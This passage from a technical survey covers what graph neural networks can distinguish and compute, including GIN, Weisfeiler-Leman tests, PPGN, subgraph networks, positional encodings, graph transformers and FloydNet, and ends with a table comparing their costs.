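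xₜ(v) = MLP( (1 + ε) xₜ₋₁(v) + Σ xₜ₋₁(u) ), summed over the neighbours u of v

An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is an ordinary neural network that alternates between multiplying by weights and applying a simple non-linear function, called the activation function. A large enough MLP can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. In GIN, the MLP both turns the sum into the vertex's new vector and embeds that vector for the next layer's sum. If the labels are one-hot, meaning that each label has its own position in the vector, the first layer needs no embedding because adding the vectors already counts the labels. For the readout, GIN adds up the vertex vectors in each layer and joins the totals into one long vector.

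Many earlier networks used a single layer of weights where GIN has an MLP. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For positive x, ReLU(wx) equals x times ReLU(w), so summing ReLU(wx) over either {{1, 1, 1, 1, 1}} or {{2, 3}} gives 5 · ReLU(w) for every weight w. Adding a constant can tell these two multisets apart, since ReLU(x − 1) sums to 0 for the first and 3 for the second. Even with constants, a single layer cannot approximate every function of a multiset.

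Morris and colleagues nevertheless proved that single layers with plain sums can match colour refinement if different labels start as linearly independent vectors, such as one-hot vectors. The two results are compatible because the single numbers 1, 2 and 3 are not linearly independent.

Learning GIN's ε had no visible benefit in the experiments. Xu and colleagues compared a version that learned ε with one that fixed it at zero, which cannot separate some contrived graphs that the first version can. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly on nine datasets, and the version with ε fixed at zero was slightly but consistently more accurate on new graphs.

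### Which functions a network can approximate

Separating power describes which pairs of graphs a network can tell apart, but a practical task usually requires computing a function of a graph, such as a molecule's solubility. *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves that a family of invariant functions that can approximate every continuous invariant function must separate all non-isomorphic graphs. It also proves the converse, that a family that separates all non-isomorphic graphs can approximate every such function once a small ReLU network is added on top.

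The proof of the first direction uses the function that is 1 on every graph isomorphic to G and 0 on all others. An approximation to within 0.1 is at least 0.9 on G and at most 0.1 on any non-isomorphic graph, so it separates G from every such graph.

The other direction is easiest to follow for graphs with n vertices and finitely many possible labels, since there are then only finitely many graphs. Fix a graph G, and for every graph H not isomorphic to it choose a function h_H in the family that separates the two. The sum

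d(X) = Σ | h_H(X) − h_H(G) |, taken over all these H,

is zero if X is isomorphic to G and positive otherwise. If δ is its smallest positive value, ReLU(1 − d(X)/δ) is 1 when X is isomorphic to G and 0 when it is not. Building such an indicator for every graph, multiplying each by the desired output and adding the results gives any invariant function. A ReLU network can carry out all these steps, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Two extra layers are enough here, and three are enough when the labels are real numbers.

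This proves that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't show how large the network must be. For graphs with ten vertices, the construction needs 12,005,168 indicators, one for each non-isomorphic graph.

Message-passing networks do not separate all non-isomorphic graphs, so they cannot approximate every invariant function. In *Universality and invariance*, Peyré (2026) proves which functions they can approximate. If every network in a family gives G and H the same output, each network is wrong by at least half of |g(G) − g(H)| on one of the two graphs, for any target function g. For example, the matching numbers of the six-cycle and the two triangles differ by one, so every message-passing network is off by at least 0.5 on one of them. Message-passing networks can therefore approximate a continuous target only if it takes equal values on every pair of graphs they cannot separate.

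Peyré's theorem is that all the remaining continuous targets are within reach, a property he calls relative universality. It does not follow from separation alone. The functions ax + b separate all points between 0 and 1, but none of them stays closer than 1/8 to x² on that interval. Message-passing networks do better because we can run several side by side, join their output vectors and feed the result into another MLP, which can approximate products as well as sums. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem then applies. It says that a family of continuous functions that contains the constants and is closed under sums and products can approximate every continuous function that respects the family's own confusions. (The inputs must form a compact set, which Peyré ensures by limiting the number of vertices and the range of the labels.)

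Peyré also shows that networks with L rounds of message passing confuse two graphs if and only if the graphs have the same colour counts after L rounds of colour refinement. He credits the general method to Waïss Azizian and Marc Lelarge and to Floris Geerts and Juan Reutter.

So a message-passing network can approximate the number of vertices that have three neighbours, which the colours determine, but not the number of triangles.

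### Size, depth, width and precision

A class of networks can be "as powerful as 1-WL" even if no single network in it can replace colour refinement on all graphs. Kostylev stresses that the definition of distinguishing power allows a different network for every pair of graphs. Grohe proves a somewhat stronger version: for every n, a single network that repeatedly applies the same layer matches colour refinement, round by round, on all graphs with at most n vertices, though the network depends on n.

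The ranking of aggregators changes if one network has to work on graphs of every size. Kostylev reports a theorem by Eran Rosenbluth and colleagues that ReLU networks using the maximum, the mean or the sum can each compute functions that neither of the other two kinds can. The sum is the best choice for separating pairs, but not for computing every function. For instance, a sum-based network would have to divide by the number of neighbours to compute a mean, and ReLU layers cannot do this exactly when that number has no upper limit.

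Depth also limits what a network can tell apart, because a network with L layers matches only L rounds of colour refinement. Kostylev gives the example of deciding whether a path of any length connects a vertex to one with a certain label. The stable colouring determines the answer, but no network with a fixed number of layers can compute the answer for all graphs, because the path may have more edges than the network has layers.

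The required width depends on the labels. Xu and colleagues assume that the possible values can be numbered, which is true of chemical elements but not of measurements that can take any real value. Sato warns that an MLP may be unable to keep the embedding injective when there are infinitely many possible values. For real-valued labels, *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) reports a proof that injective aggregation needs as many aggregators as the vertex has neighbours. If two neighbours have values a and b, the totals a + b and a² + b² together determine both values, but no single continuous aggregator can. Peyré's theorem therefore lets the width grow as needed. It does not cover networks of fixed width, networks that take means, or the widely used graph convolutional network of Thomas Kipf and Max Welling.

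The activation function matters too, because an MLP can approximate every continuous function only if its activation function is not a polynomial. Suppose a layer embeds each value using an MLP with one hidden layer whose activation function is squaring. Every entry of the embedding is then a quadratic polynomial in that value. The multisets {{1, 5, 6}} and {{2, 3, 7}} both have three elements, a sum of 12 and a sum of squares of 62, so their embeddings add up to the same total however wide the MLP is.

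Other results are known only for some activation functions. Graded modal logic is the part of C₂ in which every counting phrase ranges over a vertex's neighbours. Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved that for any formula of this logic, a single network computes the formula's truth value at every vertex of every graph. Their proof uses an activation function that turns values below 0 into 0 and values above 1 into 1. Grohe notes that the proof adapts easily to ReLU, but not in any obvious way to other standard activation functions such as the sigmoid.

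The embedding N⁻ᶻ requires very high numerical precision. If vertices can have up to 99 neighbours, N is 100, and each colour takes up two decimal places. A graph with 100 colours then needs 200 decimal places, whereas a standard 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, enough for eight colours. Grohe points out that the numbers in Xu and colleagues' proof can need exponentially many bits as the graphs grow, and that the MLPs may become exponentially large as well. Morris and colleagues' construction is much smaller. It spreads the information over vectors, and both the length of the vectors and the number of bits in each entry grow in proportion to the number of vertices, so the whole network has polynomial size. For large enough graphs, the entries still need more bits than any fixed format provides, such as the 32-bit numbers common in training.

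### Readouts that lose information

A network whose layers are all injective can still lose information at the last step. Talhi, Wolf and Monod (2026) proved in *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* that, for graphs of a given size, the output of a linear readout that does not depend on vertex order depends only on the average of the vertex vectors. Such a readout cannot tell the final values {{1, 3}} from {{2, 2}}. Embedding the vectors before adding them solves this, as it does for neighbours. Peyré's networks have a separate MLP for this, and in GIN the MLP of the last layer can do it.

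Talhi and colleagues propose a different remedy, a readout that uses the graph's symmetries to split the vertex vectors into several components and then measures each one. They tested it on 36 pairs of graphs that colour refinement fails to separate, using networks with random weights. Ordinary readouts gave almost identical outputs for the two graphs in each pair, while the new readout separated 33 pairs. They also trained five kinds of network to tell the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. Accuracy was about 45% with ordinary readouts, no better than guessing, and 100% with the new one.

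In these tests, the new information comes from the graph's symmetries, which the readout obtains from the graph itself. Message passing cannot supply it, because all vertices in the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph start alike and have six neighbours, so all 32 get the same vector. Talhi and colleagues conclude that the layers had produced useful information and the ordinary readouts had discarded it, but that cannot be what happened here.

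The six-cycle and the two triangles show how this happens. When all vertex vectors are equal, the only non-zero component is their average, which is the same for both graphs. But the symmetries of the six-cycle produce four components, while those of the triangles produce three. The readout lists the components by size, so the average appears at a different position in each list. The experiments therefore show that adding information about symmetry takes a model beyond colour refinement, but they are not evidence that ordinary readouts are what limits message-passing networks on such graphs. Talhi and colleagues also acknowledge that finding the symmetries scales poorly to large or highly symmetric graphs.

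### A yardstick from circuit complexity

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Capability of Graph Neural Networks*, measured networks by the circuits that can simulate them. They used TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and all these gates may have any number of inputs. NC¹ allows the depth to grow logarithmically with the input size, but its gates have a limited number of inputs and include no majority gates. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Complexity theorists generally conjecture that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰, but Li and colleagues described the question as open in January 2025.

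The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers, vectors whose length grows at most in proportion to n, and numbers with at most polynomially many bits. Constant-depth circuits can add n such numbers, multiply matrices, and approximate exponentials and square roots. Each layer therefore takes constant depth, and so does the whole network, which places it in TC⁰. This covers GIN, Kipf and Welling's network, and networks that weight neighbours by attention. Deciding whether a graph is connected is at least as hard as every problem in NC¹, so no such network can do it for all graphs unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. The same holds for graph isomorphism. Part of this was already known from a 2023 result by Grohe, which Kostylev describes as putting networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, in TC⁰.

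The bound from colour refinement does not depend on any unproven conjecture, and it holds for any depth, width and precision. On unlabelled graphs, a message-passing network gives the same output for a six-cycle, which is connected, and for two disjoint triangles, which are not. Colour refinement therefore already rules out deciding connectivity on these graphs, and the circuit bound adds nothing to that result.

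The circuit bound becomes informative when every vertex has its own identifier as a label. Colour refinement then gives every vertex a different colour from the start, so it no longer usefully limits the network. Kostylev cites a theorem by Andreas Loukas that, with such labels, networks built from unrestricted injective functions can compute any function on connected graphs up to a given size. The circuit bound shows how much of that power depends on the functions being unrestricted.

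More layers can make up for the restriction. Suppose that every vertex starts with its identifier and, in each layer, takes the smallest number among its own and its neighbours'. In a connected graph, all n vertices hold the same number after at most n − 1 layers, whereas in a disconnected graph at least two different numbers remain. A network with identifiers can therefore decide whether a graph is connected if the network's depth can grow with the size of the graph. The circuit bound does not allow the depth to grow in this way.

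## Choosing an architecture that separates more graphs

To separate more graphs than colour refinement, a network needs more information than the vertices' labels and their neighbours' vectors, and this requires more time, memory or preprocessing. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, a message-passing layer takes time proportional to n + m and stores n vectors.

Three familiar pairs of graphs make good test cases. Colour refinement cannot separate the six-cycle from two triangles, or decalin from bicyclopentyl, but 3-WL separates both pairs. 3-WL cannot separate the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph.

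### Networks on sets of vertices

The most direct way to climb the hierarchy is to store a vector for every group of k vertices. The k-GNN of Morris and colleagues does this for sets of k different vertices instead of ordered tuples, which saves memory. A graph with 100 vertices has a million triples but only 161,700 three-element sets. The starting vector of a set encodes the subgraph on its vertices, and two sets are neighbours if they differ in exactly one vertex. Each layer then works like ordinary message passing:

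xₜ(s) = σ( xₜ₋₁(s) W₁ + Σ xₜ₋₁(r) W₂ ), summed over the neighbouring sets r of s

Here W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is the activation function. Morris and colleagues proved that these networks match a version of k-WL that colours sets. This version is at most as strong as the usual k-WL, because the colours of the ordered tuples determine those of the sets.

With k = 3, the network can separate the six-cycle from the two triangles before the first layer, because two of the three-node sets in the two-triangle graph induce a triangle and none in the six-cycle do. With k = 2, it cannot separate them, because in both graphs every adjacent pair has two adjacent and six non-adjacent pairs as neighbours, and every non-adjacent pair has four of each.

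In a graph with 100 vertices, each three-element set has 291 neighbours, so one layer adds up about 47 million vectors. To reduce the computation, Morris and colleagues also define a local version, in which two sets are neighbours only if the vertex removed and the vertex that replaces it are adjacent. Their proof does not cover this version, and *Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse* (2019) describes it as provably weaker than the variant of k-WL studied there.

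Yet the local version can separate pairs that the full one misses, because it takes into account whether the vertex that leaves a set is adjacent to the one that enters. With k = 3, a single layer separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. Two triangles {u, v, x} and {u, v, y} are neighbours if x and y are adjacent. In the rook's graph, the vertices of a triangle lie in one row or column, and replacing any of them with the fourth square of that line gives a neighbouring triangle, so each triangle has three neighbours. In the Shrikhande graph, the only other common neighbour of u and v is not adjacent to x, so a triangle has no neighbouring triangles. The local version therefore separates a pair that 3-WL cannot, although there is no proof that it separates every pair that 3-WL does.

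### How a matrix product reaches 3-WL

2-FWL is as strong as 3-WL but colours pairs instead of triples, so a network that imitates it needs much less memory. Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Powerful Graph Networks*, built such a network, usually called PPGN, from ordinary MLPs and matrix multiplication. It stores a vector x(u, v) for every ordered pair of vertices. Each layer has three steps:

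1. One MLP turns every x(u, v) into a vector y(u, v), and another turns it into a vector z(u, v) of the same length.
2. For each position l in these vectors, the network puts the l-th entries of all the y(u, v) into an n × n matrix Yₗ, does the same for z to get Zₗ, and computes the product YₗZₗ.
3. It appends the results to the old vectors, so that each pair keeps its previous information.

The entry of the product for a pair (u, v) is

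(YₗZₗ)(u, v) = Σ Yₗ(u, w) · Zₗ(w, v), summed over all vertices w

The sum combines the vectors of (u, w) and (w, v), the two pairs that 2-FWL looks up. If the first MLP outputs 1 for colour c and 0 for all others, and the second does the same for colour d, then Yₗ and Zₗ are the colour matrices from Döring and Neuen's proof. Their product then contains the counts that 2-FWL collects. With the three starting colours S, A and N, nine such products reproduce the first round of 2-FWL.

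The multiplication is essential because adding up the y and z values separately would limit the network to the information available to 2-WL, which is no stronger than colour refinement.

Two layers are enough to distinguish the six-cycle from the two triangles. The first can compute A², where A is the adjacency matrix, and the second can compute A³. The diagonal entries of A³ count closed walks of length three, and they add up to 0 for the six-cycle and 12 for the two triangles.

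Maron and colleagues proved that PPGN separates every pair of graphs that 3-WL separates. *Expressive Power of Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2020) shows that networks of this type separate no other pairs, so PPGN is exactly as powerful as 3-WL. Since 3-WL cannot separate the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, PPGN cannot either, whatever its weights.

The first proof uses very wide layers. It allows colours to be arbitrary vectors of length a, and represents a multiset of them by sums of products of powers of their entries. For a graph with n vertices, one layer takes as many matrix products as there are ways to choose 2a things from n + 2a, which is 1,947,792 when n = 30 and a = 3. The networks in Maron and colleagues' experiments had three layers with at most 400 products each, so the theorem does not guarantee that they reach 3-WL.

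A PPGN layer stores n² vectors and takes on the order of n³ steps. Maron and colleagues estimate that a layer of the three-vertex k-GNN stores n³ vectors and takes n⁴ steps, though they say a better implementation could probably reduce the steps to n³. PPGN saves no memory or computation on sparse graphs. For a molecule with 100 atoms, it stores vectors for all 10,000 pairs, even if only about 100 bonds join the atoms. The construction also extends to k-tuples, where a generalised product of k arrays simulates k-FWL and so reaches the power of (k+1)-WL, with nᵏ vectors to store.

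### Marking or deleting one vertex

A subgraph network makes one copy of the graph for each vertex, marks that vertex in its copy, runs the same message-passing network on every copy, and pools the results. Because it marks every vertex once, the output does not depend on how the vertices are numbered.

Marking a vertex breaks the symmetry that prevents colour refinement from distinguishing the six-cycle from the two triangles. After one round, both graphs have one marked vertex, two neighbours of it, and three other vertices. The second round recolours each of those two neighbours according to the colours of the vertices adjacent to it. These are the marked vertex and one of the three others in the six-cycle, but the marked vertex and its other neighbour in the triangle. The colours now differ, so two layers are enough to separate the graphs.

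Some subgraph networks delete the chosen vertex instead. Deleting a vertex from the six-cycle leaves a path of five vertices, while deleting one from the two triangles leaves a triangle and a separate edge. Both resulting graphs have two vertices with one neighbour and three with two, so the first round does not separate them. The second round does, because each end of the path is adjacent to a vertex with two neighbours, while the ends of the separate edge are adjacent only to each other.

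Networks with one mark cannot exceed 3-WL. For each pair (u, v), they store a vector that describes v in the copy where u is marked. The starting vector depends on the labels and on whether u and v are the same vertex, and 2-FWL's starting colour records both. The network updates the vector of (u, v) by collecting the vectors of (u, w) for all neighbours w of v. 2-FWL collects the colour of (u, w) together with that of (w, v) for every vertex w, and the colour of (w, v) shows whether w is a neighbour of v. By induction, two pairs with the same 2-FWL colour have the same vector. Pooling each copy separately does not add power beyond 3-WL, because one more round of 2-FWL gives (u, u) a colour that determines all the vectors in copy u. The deletion version stays within 3-WL for the same reason.

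The argument still holds if copies exchange information, as long as (u, v) receives it only from pairs (u, w) and (w, v). *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (Ma, Pal and colleagues, 2025) lists two published subgraph networks, SUN and SSWL+, as no more powerful than 3-WL.

I²GNN is not bounded by 3-WL. It gives different marks to a vertex and one of its neighbours, which is enough to separate the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, a pair that 3-WL cannot separate. After one round, the two common neighbours of the marked vertices share a colour that no other vertex has. These two vertices are adjacent in the rook's graph but not in the Shrikhande graph, so in the second round each has a neighbour of that colour only in the rook's graph. A network with two marks has one vector for each triple of vertices, so induction on the rounds shows that it is bounded by 3-FWL, which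 is equivalent to 4-WL.

With one mark, a layer takes on the order of n(n + m) steps and stores n² vectors. For molecules, in which m is close to n, this is far fewer than the n³ steps PPGN takes. Marking pairs of adjacent vertices requires 2m copies of the graph. For a molecule, that is about twice as many as one mark requires, but a graph with 100 vertices, all adjacent to one another, needs 9,900 copies.

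### Counting chosen patterns

Ordinary message passing can also go beyond colour refinement if the starting vector of each vertex includes counts of small patterns around it, such as the number of triangles that contain it. The counts do not depend on the numbering, so the output remains invariant. Adding labels can only split colours further, so the network is at least as strong as colour refinement whatever the pattern. How much stronger it becomes depends on the choice:

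| Copies of the pattern containing each vertex | Six-cycle / two triangles | Decalin / bicyclopentyl | Rook's graph / Shrikhande graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 6 |
| Five-cycle | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | equal |
| 4-clique | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

Each pattern separates exactly one of the three pairs. The five-cycle counts in the last column are equal because, in a regular graph, they follow from the numbers of closed walks of lengths three and five, which are the same for the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph.

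A network with 4-clique counts is neither stronger nor weaker than 3-WL, because each separates a pair of graphs that the other cannot. The network separates the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph, while 3-WL separates decalin from bicyclopentyl. Rings of five and six atoms are the obvious substructures to count in molecules, while triangles and cliques are more likely to matter in social networks.

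No fixed list of patterns lets a message-passing network distinguish all non-isomorphic graphs. Suppose the list consists of every pattern with up to five vertices. Five variables are enough to express how many copies of such a pattern contain a given vertex, so 4-FWL determines all the counts and everything that message passing can compute from them. 4-FWL cannot distinguish the CFI pair over the complete graph on six vertices, so this network can't either. In general, a message-passing network that uses counts of patterns with up to p vertices, for p of 3 or more, distinguishes no more graphs than p-WL.

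Counting happens once, before training. Checking every set of p vertices takes on the order of nᵖ steps, although faster methods exist for many patterns, especially in sparse graphs. The network itself then needs no more computation than ordinary message passing. However, someone has to know in advance which patterns matter.

### Distances, walks and eigenvectors

An encoding can also describe pairs of vertices. A relative positional encoding assigns numbers ψ(u, v) to each pair in a way that does not depend on the numbering, such as the length of a shortest path between them. A variant of colour refinement called GD-WL measures how much a network can gain from such an encoding. In each round, a vertex v collects the multiset

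{{ ( cₜ₋₁(u), ψ(u, v) ) : u in V }}

Each vertex receives information from every other vertex, along with the relation ψ between them. If ψ only encodes whether two vertices are equal, adjacent or neither, the test distinguishes the same graphs as colour refinement.

Shortest-path lengths separate decalin from bicyclopentyl. The greatest distance in both carbon skeletons is five bonds, but decalin has two pairs of atoms that far apart and bicyclopentyl has four.

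Walk encodings use the powers A, A², A³ and so on of the adjacency matrix, whose entries count the walks of each length between two vertices. Spectral encodings usually start from the Laplacian matrix L, which has the numbers of neighbours on its diagonal and −1 for each pair of adjacent vertices. Using its eigenvectors directly would violate permutation invariance, because they are not unique. For the two triangles, an algorithm looking for an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 could return the vector of six ones or the vector with ones on one triangle and zeros on the other. The projection matrix of each eigenvalue is a safer choice. It is the sum of the products vvᵀ, each a column vector times the same vector as a row, over perpendicular eigenvectors v of length 1 that span all the eigenvectors for that eigenvalue. This sum is the same for every valid choice of eigenvectors.

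A complete set of walk powers is as informative as a complete set of projections, and both have distinguishing power between 1-WL and 3-WL. Neither exceeds 3-WL because 2-FWL can compute matrix products, and each projection is a combination of powers of L. Neither can distinguish the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph because, in a strongly regular graph, each entry of these matrices depends only on whether the two vertices are equal, adjacent or neither.

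The complete encodings contain up to about n numbers for each pair of nodes, so they take n³ memory. Practitioners usually keep only the first few powers, or the projections for the smallest eigenvalues. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (Flora, Black and colleagues, June 2026) proved that the equivalence no longer holds once the encodings are truncated.

Truncated spectral encodings cannot distinguish the two graphs in their first example. The first graph consists of r ≥ 2 copies of the complete graph on ten vertices, arranged in a row, with each vertex joined to its counterparts in the neighbouring copies. The second has the same arrangement, but each copy is a complete bipartite graph with five vertices on each side. Colour refinement separates the graphs in one round, because every vertex has at least ten neighbours in the first and at most seven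 in the second.

The r smallest eigenvalues of L and their projections, however, are the same for both graphs. Each eigenvalue of such a graph is the sum of an eigenvalue of the path on r vertices, which is below 4, and an eigenvalue of a single copy, which is either 0 or at least 5. The r smallest sums therefore all use 0 for the copy. Their eigenvectors are constant on each copy, so they depend only on how far along the row a vertex lies, not on how its copy is wired. GD-WL with these projections alone fails to separate the graphs, even though it uses a tenth of all the eigenvalues.

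In the other example, truncated walk encodings fail to separate a cycle of n vertices from two cycles of n/2 vertices, because short walks cannot go all the way around a cycle. Flora and colleagues proved that any number of powers below n/4 is too few, so for n = 100 the first 24 powers are not enough. The projection for eigenvalue 0 separates the two graphs by itself, because its entries are all 1/n for the single cycle, while for the two cycles they are 2/n within a component and 0 between components.

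For the six-cycle and the two triangles, n/4 is 1.5, so the proof covers only the first power. The second power separates them, since a two-step walk can go from a vertex to one of its neighbours in a triangle but not in a six-cycle.

Colour refinement and a spectral encoding with a single projection each separate some pairs of graphs that the other misses. Walk encodings separate every pair that colour refinement does, because their first power is the adjacency matrix. Someone who uses truncated eigenvectors should therefore also give the network the edges, through walk counts, shortest-path lengths or message-passing layers. Flora and colleagues recommend combining different families of truncated encodings, and a mixture did best in their test on molecules.

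Another popular encoding is effective resistance, the electrical resistance between two vertices if every edge is a one-ohm resistor. Flora and colleagues constructed two graphs on ten vertices with weighted edges that resistances alone cannot separate. In both graphs, every vertex has resistance 1.00 to two other vertices, 1.30 to two and 1.32 to five, but the edge weights differ. The pair disproves an earlier conjecture that resistances capture the whole spectrum. Flora and colleagues conjecture that similar unweighted pairs exist, but have not found one.

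Resistance is the first in a family of k-harmonic distances, which depend on the k-th power of the pseudoinverse of L, the closest thing L has to an inverse. In a tree, every edge has resistance 1, so using resistance as an edge label gives a message-passing network no information. The second distance, the biharmonic distance, depends on how many vertices lie on each side of the edge. With this label, a network needs only one layer to separate some pairs of trees that otherwise require a number of layers proportional to n. A set of 2n harmonic distances is as strong as the complete spectral encoding.

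### Graph transformers

A transformer updates every vertex using all the others. To update a vertex v, it computes a query vector q(v), along with a key vector k(u) and a value vector for every vertex u. The score of u is the dot product of q(v) and k(u), divided by the square root of their dimension. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives weights that add up to 1. The new information for v is the weighted average of the value vectors.

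This calculation doesn't use the graph's edges. On unlabelled graphs, all vertices therefore keep the same vector, as in networks that take means, and the output is the same for every graph. Information about the graph's structure has to come from encodings or other parts of the network.

Graphormer (2021) adds a learned number to each score that depends on the shortest-path distance between the two vertices. A later version, Graphormer-GD, accepts any relative encoding ψ:

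weight of u for v = f₁(ψ(u, v)) · softmax( q(v)·k(u)/√d + f₂(ψ(u, v)) )

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and f₁ and f₂ are small networks. Flora and colleagues cite a proof that Graphormer-GD separates exactly the pairs that GD-WL separates with the same encoding, and a more recent proof that this holds even without f₁. With shortest-path lengths as the encoding, Graphormer-GD can therefore separate decalin from bicyclopentyl but not the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph.

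GraphGPS, a framework from 2022, runs a message-passing layer and an attention layer side by side, adds their results and passes the sum through an MLP. In *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers*, De Schouwer, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Dong (2026) proved that GraphGPS separates no more graphs than SEG-WL, a test similar to GD-WL, when both use the same encodings. Without encodings, the limit is 1-WL. Attention doesn't raise this limit because it combines information from the multiset of all the vertices' vectors. If colour refinement fails to separate two graphs, this multiset is the same for both, so vertices with the same colour still receive the same result.

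De Schouwer and colleagues conclude that the power claimed for several graph transformers comes from their encodings, and that an expressive message-passing network with the same encodings would distinguish graphs equally well. For example, GraphGPS cannot separate the six-cycle from the two triangles without encodings. It can if each vertex receives its diagonal entry from the projection for eigenvalue 0, which is 1/6 in the first graph and 1/3 in the second. With suitable layers, the message-passing half of GraphGPS can also match colour refinement by itself, so GraphGPS avoids the failure of truncated spectral encodings.

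Attention may still be useful, because it lets distant vertices exchange information in one layer. On a graph with n vertices, standard attention takes on the order of n² steps and, if the program stores all the weights, n² memory. De Schouwer and colleagues let each vertex attend only to the k others with the highest scores and avoid storing the full table of scores, so memory grows in proportion to n, although time still grows as n². They ran the method on graphs with more than 500,000 vertices on a single graphics processor. They also proved that transformers of this kind can approximate any full-attention transformer, but this doesn't raise their level in the Weisfeiler-Leman hierarchy, because full attention has the same limit.

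Ma and colleagues asked how little a standard transformer needs to change to work well on graphs. They use random-walk probabilities as encodings. For example, a walker who takes two random steps from a vertex ends up at one of its neighbours with probability 1/2 in a triangle and 0 in a six-cycle. They make three changes:

- **Normalisation.** Transformers usually rescale every vector to a standard length, which keeps training stable but discards the length. Networks often encode how many times something occurs in the length of a vector, so this can make {{a, b}} and {{a, a, b, b}} look the same. The modified version starts out like the usual one but can learn to preserve the length.
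- **Attention scores.** The score depends on the distance between the query and the key. In the usual version, a long key can win simply because it is long.
- **Encodings.** The network adds sines and cosines of each probability at several frequencies. These contain no new information about the graph but make small differences between probabilities easier to learn.

With suitable encodings, the resulting network is stronger than 1-WL but no stronger than 3-WL. The first two changes help the network use its encodings and the third helps it read them, but none raises the limit that the encodings set. Ma and colleagues went further by adding encodings produced by I²GNN, and the combination separated some pairs of graphs that 3-WL does not.

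### Attention over pairs: FloydNet

Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*, published in January 2026, applied attention to pairs of vertices instead of single vertices. The name comes from the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds all shortest paths in a graph by checking repeatedly whether a route from i to k becomes shorter by going through some vertex j. FloydNet keeps a vector R(i, k) for each ordered pair and updates it through every intermediate vertex j, called a pivot:

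1. It computes a query from R(i, k).
2. For each pivot j, it computes a key by multiplying R(i, j) and R(j, k) by different matrices of weights and adding the results. It computes a value in the same way with two other matrices.
3. It compares the query with all n keys, applies softmax, and takes the weighted average of the values.
4. It adds the result to R(i, k) and passes the sum through a small network.

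Floyd–Warshall goes through the pivots in order, always adding two lengths and keeping the minimum. FloydNet handles all pivots at once and learns how to combine the two vectors and how much weight to give each pivot.

Although FloydNet's keys and values are sums, its softmax preserves information that 2-WL loses about which vectors came from the same pivot. The exponential of a sum is a product, so each pivot's weight multiplies a factor from R(i, j) by a factor from R(j, k), much like a term in PPGN's matrix product.

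Suppose vertices 1 and 2 are adjacent in both the six-cycle and the two triangles. For the pair (1, 2), each pivot p has a weight before normalisation that starts at 1 and doubles for each of the pairs (1, p) and (p, 2) that is adjacent. The pivot's value is 1 if it is vertex 1 or 2, and 0 otherwise. In the six-cycle, the weights are 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 2, so the weighted average of the values is 4/10. In the triangles, vertex 3 is adjacent to both 1 and 2 and has weight 4. The weights are 2, 2, 4, 1, 1 and 1, so the average is 4/11. Because the averages differ, FloydNet can separate the two graphs in one layer. With equal weights, both averages would be 2/6.

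Yu and colleagues proved that FloydNet can separate only graphs that 2-FWL, and therefore 3-WL, can separate. They did not prove that it can separate all of them, although on the BREC test set it separated exactly the pairs that 3-WL separates. One obstacle to a proof is that softmax computes averages. If all pivots have the same key and value, the output is the same for any number of them, whereas 2-FWL counts them. But every pair of vertices in an n-vertex graph has exactly n pivots, so this problem alone cannot make FloydNet fail to separate two graphs of the same size.

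The same update works for k-tuples. For each pivot p, the network takes the k tuples made by replacing one entry with p, which are the tuples that k-FWL looks up, and combines their vectors into one key and one value. For k = 1, this is ordinary attention over vertices, and for k = 2 it is FloydNet. Each version can separate only graphs that k-FWL separates, so FloydNet cannot tell the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph apart, but the version on triples might.

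On a graph with n vertices, FloydNet takes on the order of n³ steps per layer, like PPGN. A simple implementation stores n³ intermediate vectors, but Yu and colleagues wrote a program that stores only n² in the forward pass. On inputs of size 256, the simple version took 61.5 times as long as their program and used 31.6 times as much memory. They have not yet optimised the versions for larger tuples. With tuples of k vertices, these store nᵏ vectors and take on the order of nᵏ⁺¹ steps per layer. On 100 vertices, a layer on triples processes 100 million combinations of a triple and a pivot.

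### Levels and costs side by side

The resource requirements in the table are orders of magnitude for one layer, with vectors of fixed length. Memory is what the layer has to store, including any encodings.

| Architecture | Proved level | Time | Memory | Pair it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | 1-WL | n + m | n + m | Six-cycle / two triangles |
| k-GNN on three-element sets | Set-based 3-WL, so at most 3-WL | n⁴ | n³ | Rook's / Shrikhande |
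| PPGN | Exactly 3-WL | n³ | n² | Rook's / Shrikhande |
| Subgraph network, one mark | Above 1-WL, within 3-WL | n(n + m) | n² | Rook's / Shrikhande |
| Subgraph network, two adjacent marks | Not bounded by 3-WL, within 4-WL | m(n + m) | nm | CFI pair over the complete graph on 5 vertices |
| Message passing with triangle counts | Above 1-WL, within 3-WL | n + m, after counting | n + m | Decalin / bicyclopentyl |
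| Graphormer-GD with all walk powers or projections | Above 1-WL, within 3-WL | n³ | n³ | Rook's / Shrikhande |
| Graphormer-GD with k projections | Within 3-WL, can miss pairs that 1-WL separates | kn² | kn² | Rows of two kinds of ten-vertex graph |
| GraphGPS without encodings | At most 1-WL | n² | n², or n + m with sparse attention | Six-cycle / two triangles |
| Plain transformer with K random-walk encodings | Above 1-WL, within 3-WL | Kn² | Kn² | Rook's / Shrikhande |
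| FloydNet | At most 3-WL | n³ | n² | Rook's / Shrikhande |
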